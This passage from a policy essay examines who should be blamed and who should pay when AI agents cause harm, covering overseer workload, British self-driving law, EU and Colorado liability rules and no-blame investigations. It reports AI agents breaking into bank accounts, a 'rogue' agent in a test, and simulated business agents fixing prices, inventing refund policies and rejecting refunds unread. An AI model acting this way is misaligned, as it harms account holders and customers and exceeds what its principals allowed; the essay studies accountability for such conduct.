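His evidence mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision. But a competent person who saw an agent breaking into a bank account would recognise immediately that it was wrong. An agent's overseer is therefore more likely to miss such an action among everything else on the screen than to misjudge it.

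Green's second criticism is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion is unlikely to correct its errors.

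The reviewer also shields the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect face match, the three companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers him and the companies more responsible than the investigators, though the investigators could have been more thorough. The error rate was a strong reason for the investigators to look for other evidence, if they knew about it, and an equally strong reason for the chief not to give them the system.

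Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This process suits a police force that buys one system and keeps it for years. It would be much harder to apply to a company that updates its agents every few weeks, though the company could still test whether its reviewers catch errors planted among the real decisions.

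### When blaming an overseer is fair

Crootof and colleagues accept that someone with "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision may legitimately be responsible for it. Combined with Article 26's demand for training and support, this suggests five conditions:

1. **Information.** The overseer could see what the system was doing and why it was dangerous.
2. **Time.** There was long enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm.
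3. **Competence.** The overseer had the skill and training to recognise the problem and respond.
4. **Authority.** The overseer could stop the system without having to fear punishment for doing so.
5. **Workload.** The rest of the job left enough attention for this decision.

The crew of the American destroyer USS *John McCain* lacked information about its steering controls when the ship collided with another in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual, without knowing that this removed safeguards against accidentally transferring steering between stations. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its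 destroyers.

An overseer's authority can exist only on paper. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing painkillers. The company that makes it insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes them despite a high score risks prosecution. If the score is wrong and a cancer patient goes without pain relief, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the doctor.

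Blame should depend on how fully these conditions were met and on who removed any that were missing. An employer is responsible for lost attention if it gives one person too much to watch, but an operator who streams a television show while she should be watching is responsible herself. A reviewer who realises that the job is impossible should say so, and one who certifies that she read files she never opened does wrong, even if her targets made it likely.

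### A reviewer with 300 decisions an hour

Suppose that after the thefts the deployer no longer lets its agents move money without permission. It hires one reviewer, who sees 300 proposed payments an hour, of which three are fraudulent. That leaves 12 seconds for each payment. A proper check catches nine frauds in ten, but it takes 90 seconds because the reviewer has to open the customer's instructions and look up the recipient.

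At that speed the reviewer can properly check 40 payments an hour and has to approve the other 260 without doing so. Checking all 300 would take seven and a half hours of work for every hour of payments, so the deployer would need eight reviewers. LexBlog's *AI Security A Human in the Loop Is Essential Its Not Enough* (2026) points out that companies often respond to such a bottleneck by reviewing less, sometimes without any formal decision.

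A cheaper solution is software that picks out the 20 most suspicious payments each hour. Suppose those 20 include 80% of the frauds. For every 100 fraudulent payments, the two arrangements would give these results, rounded to whole numbers:

| | Reviewer checks and stops | Reviewer checks but misses | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer picks 40 payments an hour at random | 12 | 1 | 87 |
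| Software picks 20 payments an hour | 72 | 8 | 20 |

In the first arrangement, 88 frauds succeed, and the reviewer has a real chance to stop only one. Blaming the reviewer for the other 87 would be scapegoating, even if the job description clearly says that a human approves every payment. The arrangement meets neither the time condition nor the workload condition, and the person who set the workload should answer for it.

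In the second case, the reviewer spends half of each hour on proper checks and stops six times as many frauds. But the reviewer can now fairly be criticized for up to eight misses instead of one, because a better-designed job gives the overseer more chances to be at fault. Whoever chose the software and decided how many payments it should flag is accountable for the 20 frauds that nobody checked.

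The other conditions could still fail. If the screen shows the amount and the recipient but not what the customer asked for, the reviewer lacks information. If blocking a payment means filling in a two-minute form, each block takes as long as reviewing ten payments, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on speed has less authority than it seems. About seven in eight flagged payments would also be legitimate, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

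In *How AI can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) suggest another way to reduce the workload, by having humans review only the decisions that somebody appeals. This could work for a refused loan, but it would be little help to people whose accounts are already empty. Green also objects that many people harmed by a decision lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

### The British alternative

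Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a different job for the person in a self-driving car, who does not have to watch the road. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", and the government may authorise a car only if it can travel autonomously in a safe and legal way.

While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, prosecutors can't charge the human. The immunity has several limits:

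- It doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so the user still has to be sober and licensed.
- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or leaving the car where it is illegally parked.
- Users lose it if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.
- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user has not done so by a deadline.

The deadline could recreate the problem the Act is meant to solve, because someone who was reading must start driving just when the car is in difficulty. Crootof and colleagues accuse Tesla of handing control back milliseconds before a crash, which lets the company say Autopilot was off. The British rules must aim to give the user enough time to prepare and take over, and to keep the car driving safely until then. If nobody responds, the car must still cope safely. If it doesn't, the user keeps the immunity for any resulting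 offence. How well this protects people will depend on how many seconds the regulations allow.

Responsibility for the car's behaviour moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must have a good reputation and sound finances. It must ensure that the car continues to meet the safety test, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks traffic law. When a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act also creates government inspectors, whose purpose is to find out what caused an incident, not to establish blame or liability.

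Hardly any of this is in force. The sections on authorisation, immunity and inspectors had not taken effect by June 2026. A permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses started on 15 May 2026, and limits on marketing a car as "self-driving" begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. The *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* sets a target of 2027 for putting the Act into effect.

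The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's test car depended on someone watching the road, so she would have counted as an ordinary driver, as would McGee in his Tesla. Immunity therefore goes to people who don't have to watch the road, while those who supervise an unfinished system still have to rely on a prosecutor's or jury's sense of fairness.

### Whether immunity weakens vigilance

A driver who can't be prosecuted has less reason to watch the road. An alert driver might occasionally see something the car misses, such as a police officer waving traffic away from a crash, so drivers with immunity would presumably miss some chances to step in.

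How much safety is lost by giving operators immunity depends on how much the threat of punishment made them pay attention. Uber's operators knew that using their phones could cost them their jobs, and some did it anyway. More might have done so without the threat, so this doesn't show that threats are useless. But it fits Green's evidence that instructions and training can't make people reliable monitors. If attention fades whatever the penalty, immunity gives up little safety, and it stops the manufacturer from relying on a human who probably won't be watching.

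The British limits also restrict the threat of punishment to duties people can reliably meet. A user can stay sober, respond to a request to take over and leave the equipment alone. A new offence will cover anyone who switches on self-driving when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

The operator in the bank case shouldn't get the same immunity yet. Immunity makes sense only after someone has established that the system is safe without supervision, and the break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents are not. Until they are, a deployer needs people to watch them, and those people need a reason to take the job seriously. A better rule for now would protect an operator unless an alert arrived in time to act on, but would still punish one who deliberately ignored the screen.

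### Making managers answer for their agents

A law could also hold the manager who uses an agent responsible for what it does. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School raised this possibility in April 2026, after he and Harper Jung had 20 AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They told the models to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, agents invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and some formed a price-fixing cartel. The agents had to pay for their own computing, and some started dismissing most refund requests, often without reading them.

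Soltes writes that holding the individual manager responsible is perhaps "the most straightforward answer", because the manager would then have to supervise the agent. But he warns that many of the promised efficiencies disappear if a human must be involved in every decision. In the payments example, eight people would have to check the work of agents that were supposed to replace them.

Oversight is much less burdensome if managers only have to supervise sensibly. Suppose an agent refuses 300 refunds a week, a fifth of them improperly. A manager who checks 15 refusals at random, at 90 seconds each, will spend less than 25 minutes and have about a 96% chance of finding at least one improper refusal. Sampling won't catch an agent that empties accounts once in 100,000 tasks, but a cap on how much it can transfer without approval would limit the damage, and most tasks would never reach the cap.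 If the law punished managers only for failing to take such precautions, agents would keep most of their autonomy, whereas punishing managers for everything an agent did would push them to check every decision or stop using agents.

The larger danger is that managers would become the new scapegoats. A company could give the title of responsible manager to a junior employee who didn't choose the agent, can't see how the developer trained it and has no budget to monitor it. The executive who insisted on using the agent would then be safer from blame. The five conditions for blaming an overseer apply to managers too, and a manager like this fails most of them.

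The British Act suggests a more careful approach. Its regulations may require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for the information it gives the government, a duty narrow enough for one person to perform, but only with that person's consent. Consent is weak protection if refusing would mean losing a promotion, so a law on AI agents should also require that the named manager can switch the agent off and decide how many people monitor it. In the bank case, this would rule out the operator and favor naming whoever decided that one person could watch dozens of agents.

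## Liability, investigations and public hearings

Naming the right manager in advance makes it easier to decide who was at fault, but it doesn't compensate the victims. The account holders in the bank case first need their money back. They may also want the deployer to run its agents more safely and the people who had control to take the blame. Any institution that responds to an AI harm can therefore be judged on whether it compensates the victims, deters future harm, blames the people who had control, and leaves people feeling that justice was done.

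### Strict liability in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest on compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It counts AI systems as products, whether they run on the customer's own device or over the internet. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that a recent correction moved a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

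A victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release, so this test covers machines like Matthias's adaptive elevator. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defense if the defect lies in software that it can still update, even if the machine learned the faulty behavior after the sale.

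The directive also helps victims prove their claims. If a victim has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

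One defence could reopen the responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may drop this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany mostly keeps it. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer gains nothing by skipping its own tests. The break-ins of 2026 also weaken the defence for AI agents.

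A more serious limit is that the directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It excludes "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any injury or damage to property, so the account holders would probably get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this gap for agents that companies sell under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. Of the four invented cases in the mock-jury experiment, only one, about a man who fasted despite a kidney condition, involved damage that the directive clearly covers. The others involved money lost to a scammer, a leaked text and deleted business files.

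Hugging Face would get nothing either, because it is a company and the agents came from a test, not from a product on the European market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new ones, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the rules to cover testing and development. Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act would not help the account holders get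 compensation, because it sets duties for companies and gives victims no right to damages.

Some countries are also late in writing the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until it becomes national law, so some victims may have to wait.

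Where strict liability applies, it should deter well, because a manufacturer saves money by preventing any harm that costs less to prevent than to compensate. It is worse at placing blame, since careful and reckless manufacturers owe the same for the same injury. Nguyen and colleagues quote Justice Roger Traynor of California, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure the risk and spread it among the public "as a cost of doing business". This is a good reason to make the manufacturer pay, but someone whose relative has died may not want to hear the death described as a business cost, and would need another process to establish whether anybody did wrong.

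### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, the deployer could have to repay the stolen money, because it would take on the agent's share of the fault as an employer takes on an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that whether the deployer is liable would also affect jobs. If a company owed less for a mistake by software than for the same mistake by a clerk, it would have one more reason to replace the clerk.

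The comparison is difficult to apply because a court must decide who the employer is. The deployer supplied the bank agent, but the user gave it the job. If the court chose the user, the account holders could win a judgment that he has no money to pay. An employer is also normally liable only if the employee did something legally wrong. That is easy to establish when an agent empties strangers' accounts, but AI systems also make mistakes that no human clerk would make, and courts have not settled what a reasonably careful agent would have done in those cases.

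If the court held the deployer liable, victims would usually be compensated and the deployer would have a strong reason to supervise its agents. But blame would fall less reliably on whoever had control over the agent, because a small firm that rents an agent from a large developer can monitor and restrict it but can't retrain it.

### Colorado divides the fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides fault between developers and deployers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI law. The liability rule applies when an automated system influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, and the decision breaks state anti-discrimination law. The court then decides how much each company was at fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised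 or agreed to.

Suppose a lender's scoring tool discriminates against a woman and costs her $100,000. If the developer ignored obvious bias in its data and the lender ignored complaints, a court might put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the lender. The developer would then owe her $60,000 and the lender $40,000.

Colorado's rule matches liability to control more closely than strict or vicarious liability does. It also voids most contract terms in which one company agrees to cover liability for the other company's own discrimination, though companies may still buy insurance. Without this provision, a powerful developer could make all its small customers agree to pay for its mistakes, and the court's division of liability would have no effect.

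The rule is weaker on compensation. The bill creates no new joint liability, so if the developer went bankrupt, the woman might collect only the lender's $40,000 unless existing law made the lender pay the rest. The rule also would not help the account holders, because a theft is not a discriminatory loan decision.

Other parts of the bill may do more for people's sense of justice. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the evidence and the authority to overrule the system. These requirements are close to the conditions for fairly blaming a reviewer. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

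### When the user cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues prioritize compensating victims. They propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and unintentionally caused a single harm that a court can't divide among them. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of those parties.

Take a loss of $100,000. Suppose a juror would have put 10% of the fault on the victim, 30% on the deployer, 45% on the user and 15% on the AI. The juror then has to move the AI's 15 points to somebody else. The deployer can pay and the user can't. These are the amounts the victim would collect, to the nearest thousand dollars, after losing her own share:

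| Who takes the AI's 15 points | Victim / deployer / user | Proportionate liability | Unpaid share divided | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 10 / 45 / 45 | $45,000 | $82,000 | $90,000 |
| User | 10 / 30 / 60 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| Victim | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 |

Under proportionate liability, the deployer pays only for its own share of the fault. If the AI's share is assigned to the user, a victim who was 10% at fault collects less than a third of her $100,000 loss from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, she collects $90,000 from the deployer. The deployer may then pursue the user for his $60,000 share, but it will recover nothing if he has no money.

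Under the middle rule, which some American courts use, the victim and the deployer divide the user's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault. If the victim is blameless, the deployer pays the whole unpaid share, as it would under joint and several liability.

Joint and several liability protects the victim completely when a juror shifts the AI's blame to the user, but only partly when the juror shifts it to the victim herself, because she still loses $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

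The main objection is that a party may have to pay far more than its share. In one example, a defendant with 1% of the fault pays $99,000 because another defendant, with 98%, has less money. That is hard to defend as a judgement about blame, but easier to defend as a choice about who should bear a loss that the main culprit can't pay for, since otherwise the victim would bear it. A deployer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, which is the main difference from strict liability. When the victim was careless too, dividing the unpaid share seems fairer than charging all of it to the deployer.

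Such an exception has precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but make exceptions for certain kinds of toxic pollution, and the European directive allows joint and several liability among the companies it covers. The rule would give deployers a reason to prevent misuse by customers who couldn't pay for the damage, for instance by capping what an agent can transfer. It would also give them a reason to turn such customers away. Nguyen and colleagues admit that the cost could slow small companies, but they think the extra safety is worth it.

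A deployer that pays $90,000 may look like the main culprit even if the jury assigned it only 30% of the fault. A court could reduce that confusion by announcing the percentages as prominently as the award.

### A person named in advance

All of these rules lead to a payment, usually by a company. Abbott and Sarch (2019) suggest a way to hold a human criminally accountable. Every AI system would have a "Responsible Person", who could face charges when the system did something that would be a crime for a human and no one else was culpable.

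People who make or use an AI system could register a person responsible for it beforehand, and running a system without one could be an offence, like driving without a licence. But nobody knows in advance which systems will commit unforeseeable crimes, so the register might have to include nearly all of them. Abbott and Sarch think a default rule might work better. The manufacturer or supplier would be responsible for a commercial product, and suppliers could not pass that role on to consumers. For other systems, the owner would be responsible, or the developer if there were no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer.

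Whether the Responsible Person is held accountable or is just a designated scapegoat depends on what the prosecutor has to prove. In the milder version, the law sets duties of supervision and care, and she commits a crime only if she unreasonably fails to carry them out, so she answers for her own conduct. But this version leaves the retribution gap open, because there would still be nobody to punish if she did her job properly and the agent emptied the accounts anyway.

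In the bolder version, she would be guilty without any fault, perhaps with a fine as the only penalty. That would close the gap by making her a scapegoat. Abbott and Sarch reject strict criminal liability for developers elsewhere in the article because it "amounts to punishing the innocent", but they suggest that a special duty to protect society from serious risks might justify it here. The case would be stronger if she had freely accepted the role and its pay, as someone might agree to guarantee a friend's debt, although a guarantor who has to pay isn't convicted of a crime.

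Under the proposal, a company's Responsible Person would have to be an executive. This guards against the most obvious abuse, in which the company sets up a low-level employee as a "fall guy". The requirement is modeled on the American rule that senior executives must vouch for certain financial filings. An executive is more likely to have real control, though the title alone doesn't guarantee it.

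The milder version is worth having because it would deter negligence by someone with the power to prevent harm. It would not compensate anyone, and its effect on victims is uncertain. Ungless and colleagues doubt that punishing a human in place of the machine would satisfy people, though they might doubt this less if the human had ignored a warning.

### Investigations that assign no blame

A criminal trial establishes whether a particular person committed a particular offence. Preventing the next theft requires knowing more, such as why the operator's screen showed so little or why earlier alerts looked harmless. Aviation has a separate procedure for answering such questions. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard from the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation, not blame or liability. Courts can still deal with fault, but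 ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires those proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

Separating investigation from punishment is meant to produce franker evidence. An engineer who dismissed an alert has good reason to say little to a prosecutor, but she has less to fear from an investigator who can't punish her and will generally keep her statement out of court. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) notes that Annex 13 has a rule against disclosing investigation records. A national authority may still release a record if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

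*Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, also connects investigators' no-blame purpose and independence with their access to crucial evidence. The argument is based on professional experience and would be hard to test in an experiment. Vasquez's case is at least consistent with it, since she was at risk of prosecution when she gave the NTSB an account that the car's data contradicted. Her case also illustrates why investigators need data as well as interviews.

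Companies have so far arranged most investigations of AI agents themselves. OpenAI, for example, chose which week of the Hugging Face incident its outside reviewers examined. A public body with its own powers, like the inspectors under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, could have examined the first warnings in May. It would need access to the logs, the models and the staff, and the authority to decide which events to investigate.

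Such an investigation compensates nobody and deters only indirectly, by removing the excuse that nobody knew. It can show who had control. A good report would show, for example, that one person had to watch dozens of agents, and who could have changed that. But the investigators would not say that anyone deserved punishment, and an account holder who wanted to know who was to blame could easily take a report on "lessons learned" for a cover-up.

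A process separate from the safety investigation has to deal with fault, and do so reasonably soon. French investigators published their final report on the crash of Air France 447 in 2012, but an appeals court did not convict Air France and Airbus until 2026. Airlines could learn from the accident during those 14 years, while the victims' families were still waiting for a conviction.

### Questioning the company and the agent

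A public hearing could meet some of the demand for answers sooner. In the Hugging Face case, the useful witnesses would be the people who saw the early warnings and those who approved the restart. Executives who expect to be questioned in public have a reason to read the warnings they receive, though a hearing couldn't order compensation or convict anyone.

*Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?*, a forum post from July 2026, answers "Probably not!" but argues that someone should also interview and cross-examine the agent, in public or in court, to record its intentions and any mitigating circumstances. This would require developers to keep transcripts and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

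One commenter doubted that a model has access to anything like the truth about its past intentions. Another replied that a company with the weights and the full record could restart the agent from any point in the attack and ask what it intended at that moment. A third saw little point in asking, because they thought the agent's goals were already obvious.

Restarting the agent to question it would be better than asking it months later, but its answer might still be only a plausible story, like Anthropic's account of its models' beliefs, which the company had to withdraw. Restarted copies would be more useful for experiments than for interviews. Investigators could replay the moment before the break-in hundreds of times in a sealed environment, add a clear warning in half of the runs, and count how often the agent attacked anyway. This would reveal something about the agent's behaviour that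 no interview could, and show whether a simple safeguard would have worked.

Cross-examining the agent in public would also risk misdirecting blame. People blame a machine more when it seems human, and testifying would make it seem much more human. The one agent that testified would be standing in for hundreds of others. If news coverage focused on its apology rather than on the managers who restarted the test, the hearing would shift blame away from the people who had control. The case for keeping the weights and transcripts is much stronger than the case for interviewing the agent.

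### Apology, disclosure and taking part

Some victims may want an apology more than a conviction. Ungless and colleagues suggest that an effective attempt to repair the harm can defuse the wish to punish an AI system, and that people may become abusive without one. But they are discussing minor offences by machines, so this is weak evidence about cases involving stolen savings or a death.

Experiments on harm between humans give a better idea of what an apology can do. In *Apology as Aggression Control* (1989), Ohbuchi, Kameda and Agarie had an assistant make mistakes that caused students to fail at a task. The students treated the assistant less harshly if the assistant had apologised.

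The content of an apology can affect whether an injured person is willing to settle. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to settle. The offer was the same in every version. About 52% were inclined to accept it without an apology, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist expressed sympathy but took no responsibility. Accepting a settlement is not the same as giving up the wish to punish, but the result suggests that companies risk making people less willing to settle if they express sympathy without taking responsibility.

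The law tends to encourage the less effective kind of apology. Many American states keep certain apologies out of evidence, but most of those laws protect expressions of sympathy and not admissions of fault. A deployer's lawyers might therefore recommend expressing sympathy without admitting fault, which did worse than no apology in Robbennolt's experiment.

Taking part in the process can also help victims. *Restorative Justice Conferencing*, a 2013 review by Strang and colleagues, collected ten randomised trials in which some victims met the offender face to face, with a facilitator, to discuss the harm and how to repair it. Victims who did were generally more satisfied with how the authorities handled their case. The trials included only offenders and victims who were willing to meet, so the results may not apply to a victim who wants nothing to do with the company. The offenders had also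 accepted responsibility for a crime, so meeting a chief executive who disputes the company's fault would be a poor substitute.

There is much less evidence from AI cases. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found that ordinary explanations hardly changed blame, but these were short statements from the machine, not managers' accounts of what they had known. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a company's apology, its disclosure of internal records or a public hearing reduces people's wish to punish after an AI harm.

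Disclosure could easily increase public demand for punishment. OpenAI's own reports, for example, supplied much of the evidence against the company. A company that deserves blame should expect more of it when the facts come out, so officials shouldn't judge disclosure by whether it calms people down.

Aviation provides a modest model for including victims. A country with many citizens affected by an accident may appoint an expert who can visit the scene, see the facts that investigators release and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The several hundred account holders in the bank case could choose a representative with similar rights, who could also put their questions to the investigators. They would have access to the inquiry without deciding who was guilty.

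### Combining them

For the bank case, a workable combination might go like this:

1. The deployer refunds the account holders within days, and settles later with the developer and the insurers who should bear the cost.
2. An independent body takes copies of the logs, the alerts and the model before anyone can change them.
3. Safety investigators interview the staff in confidence and publish what happened, including the decisions that made it possible.
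4. Courts and prosecutors decide who was at fault, using the logs and their own interviews.
5. At a public hearing, executives answer questions from officials and from the victims' representative.

Some of these steps support each other. A company that already owes refunds risks less by apologising, because admitting fault adds little to what it must pay. But the admission could still lead to punitive damages or prosecution, so the executives with the most to apologise for might stay silent.

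Early payments to victims can also undermine the later steps. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within days of her death, and the case against the company never reached a jury. Payments should therefore not require victims to keep quiet or give up their place at a hearing.

If investigators could keep everything they collected secret, a company could hide damaging records by handing them over. Confidentiality should cover what people tell investigators, because they might not speak without it, but not the logs and emails the company already had. Under the European directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that recorded very little would have little to disclose. A duty to keep logs is therefore necessary for civil cases as well as investigations.

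The most direct conflict is between confidential interviews and public hearings. A manager who admits to an investigator that she ignored an alert may be asked about it on camera a month later. If she expects that, she may not admit it to the investigator. Holding the interviews first would help, as would barring anyone at the hearing from seeing or quoting her statement. She could still refuse to answer at the hearing if the answer might incriminate her, but some viewers would take her refusal as proof of guilt.

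A Responsible Person would make this worse. She would have the most to lose from a frank investigation and, as an executive, might have power over the staff investigators want to interview. Those staff would need protection from dismissal, and the company should not choose their lawyers.

Even with these rules, confidentiality will sometimes protect someone who deserves punishment. Suppose the manager tells investigators that she understood the alert and ignored it to meet a deadline. Prosecutors could still charge her, but they would have to prove her state of mind from emails and other witnesses, and they might fail. The investigators would know how to prevent the next theft, but the account holders might see her go unpunished.
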